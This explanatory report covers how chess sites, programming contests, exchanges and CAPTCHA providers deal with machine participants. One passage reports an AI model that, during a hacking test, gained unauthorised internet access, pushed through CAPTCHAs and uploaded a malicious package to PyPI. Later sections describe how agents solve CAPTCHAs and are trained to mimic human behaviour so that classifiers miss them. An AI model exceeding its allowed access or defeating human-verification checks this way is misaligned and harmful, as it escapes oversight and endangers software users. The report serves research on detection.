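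A search can settle a cheating case when statistical evidence is inconclusive. In October 2024, officials at the Spanish team championship found a phone hidden in a toilet, and suspicion fell on the grandmaster Kirill Shevchenko. FIDE eventually revoked his grandmaster title and banned him for three years, with one year suspended. Losing the title is a severe penalty for a professional, and unlike the owner of a poker bot, he could not start again under another name.

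### Closing accounts online

An online chess site cannot search its players' homes, and it has far more players to watch than an in-person tournament does. Chess.com closed 148,623 accounts for fair-play violations in June 2026, including 18 that belonged to titled players (*Bears, Bullet, Brilliant*, 2026). It closed 163,856 in May 2026 (*Ratings, Prizes, And More This Month At Chess.com*, 2026) and 21,404 in October 2021 (*Chess.com Month in Review*, 2021).

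Some of this rise comes from the site's growth, but the site is also closing a larger share of its users' accounts. It closed 0.3% of monthly active users' accounts in mid-2025, when the fair-play team had 30 people, according to TarjeiJS's *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures*. By January 2026 the share was 0.52%, according to the company's *Fair Play Update* (2026). As with poker bots, closures alone cannot show whether cheating or detection increased.

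When the site closes a cheat's account, it also gives opponents back the rating points they lost to that account. In June it returned 46,097,527 points, about 310 for each closed account, which suggests that many of these accounts had played a good number of games before the site acted.

Figures on mistakes are harder to interpret, because Chess.com reviews its own decisions and some innocent people will open another account or leave instead of appealing. From January to March 2025 it closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or about 56, according to *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*. That would be an excellent record if the appeals caught every error.

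Poker sites have no good estimate of how many bots they miss, but Chess.com has tried to estimate how many players cheat in Titled Tuesday, its regular event for titled players. According to the *Chess.com Fair Play Report*, analysts count the players who did much better than expected and subtract the number who should have done so by luck. The remainder is their estimate of the number of cheaters, which they can make without identifying them. The estimate was almost always below 2% of participants but usually above zero. Between March 2023 and March 2024, the site closed the accounts of 1.1% of participants for cheating in the event, close to the estimate for the same period. If the estimate is sound, the site was catching a large share of the cheaters.

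The weak point is the number expected by luck, which depends on knowing the players' true strength. In *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*, Regan lists his assumptions. His formulas come from in-person blitz games in 2019. He adjusts the ratings of young players, who had few rated games during the pandemic, and subtracts 60 points because Titled Tuesday allows less time per move. He argues that if one of these assumptions were badly wrong, or if cheating were widespread, some other error would have to cancel it almost exactly to produce his results. This is good evidence against widespread cheating, but the analysis would not reveal a few careful cheaters.

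Since September 2025, Chess.com has required entrants in its prize events to use Proctor, software that lets staff watch them at home on two cameras, listen to the room and see which programs are running. According to *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* (Korley, 2025), account closures in prize events fell by half, and seven of the remaining closures came from events that did not use Proctor. In the first weeks of the requirement, staff closed six accounts over violations they saw on video and did not need statistical review for any of them. Typically, someone was playing under another person's name or taking advice from a friend in the room.

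Korley is a Chess.com adviser, and closures could also have fallen because the remaining cheats had become harder to detect. But the fall coincided with a requirement that made cheating much harder, and the suspicious off-camera performances that used to need long investigations had nearly vanished. The requirement is intrusive, and it has drawn complaints about lag and about conflicts with the VPNs that some players use for privacy. Professionals will accept this for prize money, but millions of casual players probably wouldn't for a five-minute game.

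### Programming contests

In a programming contest, entrants write code to solve a set of problems, and a judging system runs the code against hidden tests. A correct solution passes whether a student or an AI model wrote it. Each entrant submits only a few short programs, compared with a chess player's hundreds of moves, and organizers have no equivalent of the engine's preferred move to check them against.

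Codeforces, one of the largest programming contest sites, restricted AI in September 2024, within days of OpenAI's release of o1, a model much better at contest problems than its predecessors. Codeforces founder Mike Mirzayanov announced that contestants could still use AI to translate a problem and complete minor bits of code, but could not give a model the problem to solve or ask it for the main idea. AtCoder, a Japanese site, also bars contestants from using generative AI on the problems in its rated algorithm contests, except to translate them. Both rules depend on what a contestant asks a model to do at home, which the site cannot see.

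Programming contest sites can compare submissions with one another, as they already did to catch people who shared code. This catches contestants who submit nearly identical programs, but a model can write many different solutions to one problem, and two honest contestants may write similar code when the problem is simple. Sudden improvement is also weak evidence of AI use, since students do improve suddenly on their own.

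The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) instead keeps AI out by controlling the room where students compete. At its finals, each team of three shares one computer in a supervised hall, without internet access or personal devices. At the 2025 finals in Baku, AI companies tested their systems on the same problems, outside the official ranking. OpenAI's system solved all 12 within the five-hour limit and Google's solved 10, while the best student team solved 11. The students' medals still reflected their own ability because they had no access to such systems during the contest.

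An online ranking has no such protection. Contest ratings depend on finishing order, so each undetected entrant who uses a model lowers the ratings of the honest contestants who finish below them, even though those contestants performed no worse. By 2025, models could already outscore the best student teams, and a high online rating has since been weaker evidence that its holder can program. An employer or coach who relies on one needs to see the person work.

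By contrast, capture-the-flag security contests, where teams break into practice systems to find hidden pieces of text, have generally let players use any software they could find or write. An automated system could therefore enter without much argument. Mayhem, which had won a machines-only contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2016 and came last. In a 2025 event for both people and AI agents, which the research group Palisade helped organise, the best agents finished in the top 5%. Allowing any tool did little harm while the tools were weak, but now the final ranking can reflect who has the best agent.

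### Letting machines compete in the open

Organisers who cannot keep machines out, or do not want to, can allow them openly. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a six-game match in which each could consult an engine (History of Information, *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*). Later "freestyle" events let entrants play with an engine, without one, or by copying its moves. When everyone may use a machine, organisers have no ban to enforce, but the contest then measures something else, such as how well people choose and supervise their software.

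Chess engines also have their own championships. At the 2023 world software championship, every program ran on the same type of computer so that the richest team could not win by buying a faster one. Chess.com keeps machines separate by offering labelled bots, which people can play without breaking a rule, and by leaving those games out of its count of games between people.

AtCoder has let AI systems compete with people in its heuristic contests, in which entrants find the best solution they can to a problem with no known perfect answer. At its 2025 world finals in Tokyo, an OpenAI system competed openly against twelve invited programmers and finished second to Przemysław Dębiak. That December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won one of the site's regular online heuristic contests.

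AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest in which people and machines predict the same events, in September 2026. It was the first time an AI had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). A forecasting site can accept that result because its readers want accurate predictions and may not care who makes them. Chess spectators, and universities that send students to the ICPC, care a great deal whether the competitors are human. Organisers can rank humans separately, but they then have to check that everyone in that ranking is competing without a machine.

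## How have financial exchanges dealt with computer traders?

Stock and options exchanges restricted computer traders for about twenty years, then switched to supervising them. Software now sends most of the orders on large exchanges, and a licensed firm is responsible for each one. US exchanges must file rule changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes the filings with the exchanges' reasons, so outsiders can check why most of these restrictions began and ended. They can rarely do this for a poker site's rules.

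### The typing machine

In 1987 Thomas Peterffy, the founder of the brokerage Interactive Brokers, wanted to automate his trading on Nasdaq, an electronic market where users typed their orders into a terminal. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012), his engineers wired the terminal to their own computer, which chose the trades and sent them by itself. A senior Nasdaq official saw this, said that all orders had to go through the keyboard, and gave the group a week to fix it. The engineers then built a machine that pressed the keys with rubber fingers and typed very fast on busy days.

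The story rests largely on Peterffy's own account, which he repeated in an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2015). By his account, the rule covered how an order was entered into the terminal but not who or what had chosen it, so a typing machine complied. The rule probably helped the dealers on the other side of the trades, who could not update their prices as fast as a computer could act on them, but the official in the story does not give this reason. In the 1990s, exchanges began letting traders connect their computers directly, as WUWM (2012) reports, so computers no longer had to enter orders through a keyboard.

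Another Nasdaq rule shows the dealers' interest more clearly. Many dealers had stopped trading during the crash of October 1987, so in 1988 Nasdaq made them all join its Small Order Execution System (SOES), which filled small customer orders automatically at the dealers' quoted prices. Day traders soon began trading ahead of dealers who were slow to update their quotes, and became known as "SOES bandits", according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. The NASD, the dealers' association that ran Nasdaq, announced a ban on SOES orders for professional trading accounts, which the SEC approved in December 1988.

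The SOES bandits were people, and the dealers objected to their speed. The NASD, an association of dealers, decided how to police these unwelcome customers, and it pursued them too eagerly. In 1996 it settled an SEC case over its failure to enforce its own rules properly. The SEC cited its harassment and unfair treatment of firms that specialised in SOES trading.

### Rule 80A and volatile days

After the 1987 crash, many people blamed program trading, in which computers help traders buy or sell baskets of stocks at once. The New York Stock Exchange responded with Rule 80A, which the SEC approved in April 1988. In its later form the rule covered only index arbitrage, though writers often call it a limit on program trading. A trader doing index arbitrage might, for example, buy a future on a stock index and sell the stocks in the index when the future becomes cheaper than the stocks.

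The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007) describes how the rule worked in its final form. When the exchange's index had moved 2% from the previous day's close, traders could enter index arbitrage orders only on terms that would not push prices further in the same direction. For example, if the market had fallen and a stock had just traded down to $50.00, an index arbitrageur could sell only at $50.01 or more, while anyone else could sell at $49.99. The restriction was lifted once the index had returned to within 1% of the previous close.

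The rule was meant to calm the market and reassure investors. After another plunge in October 1989, the exchange proposed tightening it in response to what WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* called public outrage, but most of the comment letters to the SEC opposed the change.

Originally, a 50-point move in the Dow Jones Industrial Average triggered the restrictions. That was about 2.5% of the index in early 1988 but only about 0.6% ten years later. The exchange imposed the restrictions 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998, or more than once per trading day on average. After the exchange switched to a percentage trigger in 1999, they became rare again, and it imposed them only once in 2004 and 2005 combined.

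The exchange repealed the rule in October 2007. It had concluded that the restrictions neither restrained nor increased volatility, and that markets were as likely to turn around without them. Index arbitrage was also only one of many strategies by then. The SEC had already doubted in 1999 that it made sense to single out a strategy that keeps stock and futures prices in line. But the exchange moved its definitions of index arbitrage and program trading to its order-tracking rule, because firms still had to report both kinds of trade.

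### Options exchanges and the single keystroke

Around 2000, the options exchanges wrote rules against computer-generated orders as such. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a stock at a set price, so its value changes with the stock's price. Market makers, the dealers who continually offer to buy and sell, may have to revise many option prices after one move in a stock.

At the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), a system called RAES filled small customer orders automatically at the displayed price and assigned a market maker to take the other side. If a market maker was offering an option at $2.10 when news made it worth $2.30, a computer that reacted first could buy ten contracts, each covering 100 shares, before the price changed. The market maker would lose $0.20 × 100 × 10 = $200, and might lose it again on the next order.

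CBOE's Rule 6.8A protected market makers from automated customers. According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000), exchange members could not use CBOE's electronic routing system to send an order that a computer had created and sent without manual input, if RAES, the exchange's automatic execution system, could fill it at once. Computers could still send limit orders that improved on the best displayed price, and barred orders could still reach the trading floor by telephone. The exchange argued that its business depended on market makers and that automated customers would have a significant advantage over them. The SEC accepted this argument and noted that it had already approved a similar rule for the International Securities Exchange (ISE), a new all-electronic competitor.

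The rule's weak point was the phrase "manual input". Before the SEC approved the rule, Susquehanna, a trading firm that supported it, warned that traders would have somebody press a key to send each computer-generated order. Two months after the approval, CBOE reported in a filing published by the SEC (2000) that traders had been doing this to get round other exchanges' bans. CBOE proposed to treat an order as automated even if a person had taken a "minimal" part in sending it. It did not want to specify a number of keystrokes, since traders would add one more.

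Interactive Brokers, whose customers used such software, objected. Its general counsel, Battan (2001), wrote in *Proposed Rule Change by the Chicago Board Options Exchange* that brokers would have to enforce a rule they had no way of checking, because orders reached them as data over a network and software could imitate a person typing. He also asked how the exchange would treat a trader whose computer suggested orders, and who considered each one before accepting or deleting it with a single key. That trader is exercising judgement, like the airline passenger who approves a booking that an assistant has prepared. Because the exchange would decide such cases one by one, Battan expected it to be strictest with the brokers whose customers did best against its market makers. He was defending a client's interests, but the NASD's treatment of the SOES firms shows that his fear was reasonable.

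CBOE seems to have conceded this point. Its circular to members, *Electronically Generated and Communicated Orders* (2002), described a violation as sending an order without any manual intervention, "however minimal", just beforehand. On that reading, one keystroke was enough to make an order legal. In 2003 Susquehanna was still asking regulators to deal with traders whose software prepared orders for a person to send with one keystroke.

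### Why the options bans ended

The Philadelphia Stock Exchange, which had adopted its own ban in September 2000, was the first to drop it. Susquehanna objected that computers would immediately exploit every slow or mistaken quote, so market makers would offer to trade in smaller amounts. The exchange replied that it had upgraded its systems and wanted the additional orders, especially with ISE already competing for them and another electronic exchange about to open. The SEC approved the repeal in October 2003. In *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2003), it said it expected faster trading and narrower gaps between buying and selling prices.

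The other exchanges followed within eighteen months. In August 2004 ISE began to admit computer-generated orders that trade immediately or are cancelled, but it still barred many of those that wait in the order book. ISE was concerned that other firms would act as market makers without accepting a market maker's duties, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval to a Proposed Rule Change* (2004). For a few months, ISE and CBOE barred nearly opposite kinds of order, each to protect its own market makers.

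CBOE deleted Rule 6.8A in January 2005. By then, its market makers could manage their exposure quickly enough without the rule, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005). CBOE kept, as a pilot, a rule barring certain traders from sending more than one order on the same side of an option class within 15 seconds. The exchange could check compliance from its own records, whether a person or a computer had sent the orders. ISE removed the rest of its ban in March and cited both rivals' repeals in its SEC filing.

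The bans lasted about five years. Enforcement was poor throughout, but the filings give other reasons for the repeals: better software had reduced the harm to market makers, and exchanges that banned computers were losing business to competitors. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that countries that restrict AI will face the same competitive pressure.

ISE later protected its members without asking whether a customer was a machine. Under a rule change approved by the SEC (2009), it stopped giving customers the priority in the queue that it reserved for the public if they placed more than 390 options orders a day on average over a month, which is one order for every minute of the trading day. The limit applied to people as well, and computers that stayed under it kept their priority.

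### Making a firm answer for every order

Nasdaq had taken a different approach before the options bans began. Until 1998, the NASD interpreted a rule on the physical security of its terminals as forbidding brokers to give customers direct electronic access to SOES. That year, it told its members in a notice that customers' orders could now pass through a broker's computers into Nasdaq's systems without anyone retyping them (NASD, 1998).

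In return, the broker had to accept responsibility for the orders. On SelectNet, another Nasdaq trading system, the conditions were the same whether or not a person had chosen the trade. The broker had to acknowledge its responsibility in writing to the NASD, describe its own system, and sign an agreement with each customer. Every order carried the broker's identifier. The broker also needed controls to catch unauthorised orders, orders beyond a customer's credit limit and attempts to manipulate prices. It had to honour every resulting trade and let the NASD examine its records, and Nasdaq could cut off its connection at once.

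Some brokers let fast-trading customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier without checking them first, a practice called naked access. WatersTechnology's *SEC Scraps Naked Access* reported that all five SEC commissioners voted to end it in November 2010. The resulting Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with access to an exchange to block orders before they reach it if they would exceed set credit or capital limits, or if they look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker generally has to control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

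A rule like the SEC's Rule 15c3-5 depends on how well firms carry it out. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a large US broker, sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate and fined it $12 million in the first case under the rule. The loss did far more damage than the fine, and a competitor bought Knight in 2013.

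The European Union regulates trading algorithms themselves as well as their access to the market. MiFID II, its main law on securities markets, has applied since January 2018. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides details such as the timing, price or size of an order "with limited or no human intervention". CBOE needed nearly the same definition for its ban and could not make it work. Traders have less reason to evade the definition in MiFID II, because firms that meet it take on duties but keep their access to the market. A firm must tell its regulator that it trades this way, test its algorithms away from the live market, and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once with a "kill switch". Some exchanges also offer their own switches. *Nasdaq ISE plans to expand Kill Switch risk protection* describes an optional one that lets members cancel their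 quotes and orders and block new ones.

MiFID II also requires exchanges to have their members flag each order generated by an algorithm and identify the algorithm and who is responsible. In the United States, FINRA, the successor to the NASD, instead requires the people mainly responsible for designing a broker's trading algorithms to pass an exam and register as securities traders.

India has extended identification to ordinary investors. In February 2025 its regulator, SEBI, ruled that every algorithmic order placed through a retail broker must carry an identifier issued by the exchange. The rule was due to start on 1 August 2025, but SEBI later gave all brokers until 1 April 2026 to comply. Companies that sell algorithms must register with the exchanges, and the broker is responsible for what they supply. Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if the algorithms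 send orders faster than a set rate, initially ten a second. SEBI exempted the slowest home-made algorithms, which would take the most effort to check relative to the harm they could do.

### One order through the checks

Suppose a trading firm in Amsterdam, licensed under MiFID II and a member of the local exchange, runs an algorithm that decides to buy 2,000 shares at €50. Before the firm first used the algorithm, staff tested it, a named person approved it, and the firm gave it an identifying code.

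The order goes first to the firm's risk controls. They compare its price of €50 with the current market price, and its total value of €100,000 with the firm's maximum. They also check how many messages the algorithm has sent in the last few moments. If the algorithm had mistakenly asked for 2 million shares, the controls should block the order. If the order passes, the firm attaches a code identifying the algorithm that made the decision, in place of a human trader's identity.

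The exchange accepts the order because it arrives over a member's connection, and applies its own price and volume limits. After the trade, a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and holds the firm, or a larger firm that has guaranteed it, liable for the €100,000. The trade can therefore be settled even though the algorithm cannot owe money.

A regulator who later suspects manipulation can start from the trade, find the code, and ask the firm who approved the algorithm and what it was supposed to do. If an outside customer sent the order through the firm, the record also identifies the customer. The code doesn't show whether the firm labelled the order honestly. Some traders will mislabel orders, but a licensed firm risks its business by doing so, and an inspector can compare the labels with the firm's computer logs.

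### Regulation AT and AI traders

US futures regulators tried to go further and register the traders themselves. In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed Regulation AT, which would have required firms that traded by algorithm through a direct connection to a futures exchange to register if they had not already. They would also have had to keep their source code where the government could inspect it without a subpoena. Trading firms regard their code as their most valuable secret, and this requirement drew the strongest opposition. A 2016 revision limited registration to larger traders and required the commission's approval before officials could see any code.

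The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020. In December it adopted principles that require exchanges to prevent, detect and limit disruption from electronic trading, but let the exchanges decide how. Access to firms' code would have given officials little they could use quickly, because reading a program's code seldom shows how it will behave among thousands of others. Registration would have been more useful, because some of the largest futures traders bought and sold only for themselves and answered to the CFTC less directly than brokers did.

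Code would be even less informative about a trader built on an AI model, because the model's behaviour comes mostly from training. In its 2026 annual oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval or beyond the authority their users meant to give them, and that a long series of automated steps could be hard to trace. It advised brokers to monitor what agents can access, record what they do and decide where a person must approve an action. FINRA did not propose to bar agents, and it holds firms to the same rules whatever technology they use.

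### Speed bumps

An exchange can also reduce the advantage of being fast. IEX, a US stock exchange approved in 2016, sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The delay protects "pegged" orders, whose price IEX adjusts automatically to follow the best price on other exchanges.

Suppose the highest price anyone will pay for a stock falls from $10.00 to $9.99. A fast trader learns of this after 150 microseconds and tries to sell to a pegged order on IEX that is still at $10.00. The cable delays the trader's order by 350 microseconds, so it reaches IEX's trading system at 500 microseconds. If IEX learns of the change at 300 microseconds, it has already moved the pegged order to $9.99 by then, whereas without the cable the trader's order would have arrived before the move.

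The stock exchange IEX delays everyone's orders by sending them through the same cable, so it does not have to detect computer traders or define them. But the delay is less than a five-hundredth of a normal human reaction time, too short to let a person act faster than a computer. It protects slow investors only through software that IEX runs on their behalf. Orders at a fixed price are not protected, because a message to cancel one is also delayed.

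Some exchanges have wanted to delay only one side of a trade. Cboe, the company that owns CBOE, proposed a delay of up to four milliseconds on its EDGA stock exchange for orders that would trade immediately, while market makers could change their quotes without delay. The proposal had the same aim as Rule 6.8A, but it applied whether a person or a computer entered the order. The SEC rejected it in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that it avoided unfair discrimination.

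### Why supervision works better than the bans did

Exchanges have an advantage over poker sites because almost nobody can reach them directly. A poker player needs only an account, but a trader must become a member of the exchange or go through one, and there are few enough members for a regulator to know them all. Each member has money on deposit and a licence that it cannot replace by signing up under another name. It can therefore lose much more than a poker bot's owner, who may lose a few hundred dollars along with an account. Knight lost its independence as a result of 45 minutes of faulty trading.

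Complete records matter nearly as much, and exchanges did not always have them. The NASD built its Order Audit Trail System, approved in 1998, partly because its 1996 settlement with the SEC required it. Investigators can use such records months later to reconstruct what an account did, so supervision does not depend on recognising a machine while it trades.

Market makers also stopped needing the bans once they had automated their own trading. Peterffy and Battan (2002) were still asking in *Why Haven't Dealers and Exchanges More Fully Automated the Handling and Execution* why dealers lagged behind the rest of American industry in automation. Within a few years, dealers were among the fastest computer traders. Poker sites cannot expect the same change, because their customers come to play the game themselves.

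Supervision of this kind tracks who is responsible, but firms can still do harm together. On 6 May 2010 the Dow fell by almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to a joint SEC and CFTC report published that September, a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

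High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and passed them rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume without adding any lasting buyers. The selling program sold more as volume rose. If trading rose from 20,000 contracts a minute to 60,000, for example, its sales would rise from 1,800 a minute to 5,400. The program finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours. In the confusion, over 20,000 trades in individual securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

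The seller was a well-known company placing genuine orders. Rule 15c3-5 came six months later, but it would probably not have stopped those orders, because a broker checks its own customers' orders and cannot predict how other traders' programs will react. Records helped only afterwards. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. Sarao, who had reached the market through licensed brokers, later pleaded guilty.

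An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted the fall in futures by stopping trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to rise. US stock exchanges have since adopted rules that pause trading in an individual stock when its price moves too far, and these pauses apply to every trader, human or machine.

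## Can a test still tell a person from a machine?

Stock exchanges no longer need to know whether a trader is a machine, because a licensed firm is responsible for every order. Websites usually have nobody to hold responsible for a first-time visitor, so many use a test instead. The best AI models can now solve most of the older puzzles. They still behave differently from people while solving them, and many sites score that behaviour, but this scoring also flags real people as machines. Even a test that machines can't solve doesn't keep out someone who pays a person to take it.

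### The original idea

Luis von Ahn and colleagues set out the theory in *CAPTCHA: Using Hard AI Problems for Security* (2003). The name is short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person questions a hidden respondent and guesses whether it is human. In a CAPTCHA, a program asks the questions and marks the answers, even though no program should be able to pass. The program can mark a distorted-text test without reading the distorted word because it chose the word before distorting it.

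Under their definition, a test is a CAPTCHA if at least a share α of people can each pass it with a probability above β, and if researchers could turn any program that passes with a probability above η into a solution to a hard AI problem. With α at 95%, β at 90% and η at 1%, for example, at least 95% of people would each pass more than nine times in ten, and researchers could use any program that passed more than once in a hundred tries to solve such a problem. The definition allows up to 5% of people to fail every time, regardless of who they are.

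Von Ahn and colleagues called an AI problem hard if no existing program solved it and AI researchers agreed that it would be difficult to write one that did. A CAPTCHA relies on such a problem, so a test can stop being a CAPTCHA as AI improves. They considered this a benefit because either the test keeps programs out of websites or someone breaks it and solves a useful problem. They also wanted the code and data to be public, so that security would come from the difficulty of the problem rather than secrecy.

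### From distorted text to invisible scores

AI researchers soon wrote programs that could solve CAPTCHAs. In 2003 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, published a program that read one common text CAPTCHA 92% of the time. In 2014 Google reported that its software could read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Its reCAPTCHA service began asking visitors to pick out images instead, such as every square that contains a traffic light. When programs learned to do that too, providers such as Arkose Labs turned to small logic games in which the visitor rotates an object or matches icons (Liu, Luo and colleagues, *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, 2026).

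By 2023 machines were better than people at some of these tests. For *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds that popular websites used, and compared their results with published results for bots. People took 9 to 15 seconds on each distorted-text puzzle and got 50–84% of them right, depending on the version. Bots took less than a second and were almost always right.

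Many websites now leave the test to a specialist provider. The visitor's browser sends the provider the answer along with other data, the provider issues a token if it believes the visitor is human, and the website checks the token with the provider, according to *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023), a study of these providers and of the services that sell solutions to their tests. The other data also lets the provider judge how the visitor behaves, or skip the puzzle altogether. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, released in 2018, normally shows no puzzle and gives the website a score from 0 to 1. Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* reports that Google says it looks at mouse movements, typing patterns and browsing history.

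Invisible scoring abandons much of the original idea. Providers keep their rules secret, as poker sites do, so the test is no longer public. Writing a program that moves a cursor like a person also doesn't solve a problem that AI researchers care much about.

### What AI models can now solve

In 2025 AI systems still failed many puzzles. Halligan, a general-purpose solver that Teoh and colleagues presented at a security conference that year, solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles across 26 types. On Open CaptchaWorld, a benchmark of 20 puzzle types by Luo and colleagues, the best agent solved 40% and people solved 93.3%.

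Newer models have scored higher than that. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues had found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solved every puzzle of one type in Open CaptchaWorld, in which the solver picks out a named animal. They also solved 80–90% of the "Bingo" puzzles, in which the solver swaps two cells of a grid to complete a line.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, tested eight models in June on ten kinds of puzzle. Each model worked through the page one action at a time, seeing the result of each, until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or steps. On uncluttered pages, average success rates ranged from 9.4% for Qwen-Max to 90% for Claude Opus 4.6. Opus read all the distorted text correctly but succeeded only 55.5% of the time when it had to click icons in a set order. Its average fell to 79% when the page contained distracting material, and it solved 62% of the harder versions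 of five kinds of puzzle.

In September, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger comparison with people. On 4,000 puzzles, three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, and two human annotators averaged 94.1%. A small model whose weights anyone can download scored 11.4% at first and 71.7% after the researchers trained it on similar puzzles. An attacker may therefore not need the strongest commercial models.

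None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, and the anecdotes about those models conflict. During a hacking test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model gained unauthorised access to the internet and tried to open an account on PyPI, a public index of Python software. Syzov (2026) reports for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that the model's attempts at the site's CAPTCHA take up hundreds of pages of the 1,022-page transcript. The CAPTCHA only delayed the model, which eventually uploaded a malicious package, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026).

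In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) discussed this episode alongside unofficial reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of a game made of increasingly absurd CAPTCHAs. He wrote, "It's hard to know what to believe right now." Both accounts could be true, because a model's success depends heavily on the puzzle and on the software that connects the model to the page.

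### Why the studies disagree

The best model scored 90% in the June study, but the best score on a different set of puzzles in February was 5.9%. The February set used 27 new kinds of puzzle that Liu and colleagues designed to defeat AI agents. They kept a kind only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial batch and people solved more than 90%. People solved 98.8% of the final set, taking about 31 seconds per puzzle. The selection rule partly explains the gap between people and Gemini 3 Flash, though the other models also did badly. Designers could still find puzzles that people solved and the models of early 2026 rarely did, but that doesn't show that the CAPTCHAs on ordinary websites are safe.

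Average scores also depend on the mix of puzzles. *MCA-Bench* (2025) reports accuracy above 96% on simple tasks and as low as 2.5% on tasks that need several steps or physical interaction, so changing the proportions could produce almost any average. *COGNITION* (2025), which compares several studies, notes that models often describe the right target but give coordinates the test rejects.

The software that connects a model to a browser also affects its success rate. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 in three of these programs, called agent frameworks, and got success rates of 0%, 1.5% and 4.4%. Zhang and colleagues reported that every agent using one popular framework scored zero on six of the 18 kinds of puzzle in MirrorCAPTCHA, a 2026 benchmark. Before training, their own small model solved 56.6% of the puzzles in the four kinds that submit automatically, and almost none in the sixteen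 kinds where it had to press a button to submit. Its low score mostly reflected a failure to submit answers, which a developer can correct more easily than poor visual perception.

Researchers also count success differently. Roundtable, a company that sells bot detection, tested three models on Google's image puzzles in 75 trials, allowing up to five puzzles per trial. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. On single puzzles, however, Claude solved 47% of the easiest type and none of the hardest. GPT-5 did worst largely because it reasoned for so long that the puzzles expired.

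### Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle

A test can also reject a correct answer if the visitor reached it in an unusual way. Song and colleagues repeated eight of their ten kinds of puzzle and also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving them. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 88% to 23.8%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 45%. In October, Song, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* that GPT-5.5 passed 80% of such tests with their own agent framework and 66.7% with an existing one. The researchers wrote these checks, and commercial providers may use stricter ones, but the best result rose by more than thirty percentage points in four months.

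*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (Rmus, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) compared 97 people with 150 runs by agents using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The comparison used 30 short tasks, mostly from cognitive psychology, such as recalling a string of digits or judging whether a rotated shape is a mirror image. On 13 of the tasks, including two CAPTCHAs, the agents' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that labels each run as human or machine, on details such as the order of clicks and how a participant's choices changed after a loss.

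The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen agent as more machine-like than a randomly chosen person, so random guessing would score 0.5. On the 13 matched tasks, its AUC averaged 0.55 when it was given only the results and 0.88 when it was given the behaviour.

An AUC of 0.88 is good evidence that people and agents score differently, but a test with that AUC is weak at blocking agents without also blocking real people. If the scores of people and agents formed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that flagged only 1% of people would catch about 25% of agents. A site could do better by combining several tasks, but this would take more of its visitors' time.

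Agents can also learn to imitate people. On three text-based tasks, the classifier labelled the ordinary agents as human in at most 20% of runs. Models that the researchers trained to match human behaviour on a given task passed as human in 66% of runs on average, and the best of them in 90.5%. When those models faced a different task, the average fell to 20%. A provider can therefore keep some advantage by continually changing its tasks, at least until attackers collect data on the new ones. Three of the four researchers work for the company Proof of Human, and all the human participants came from one recruitment site, so the results need repeating elsewhere.

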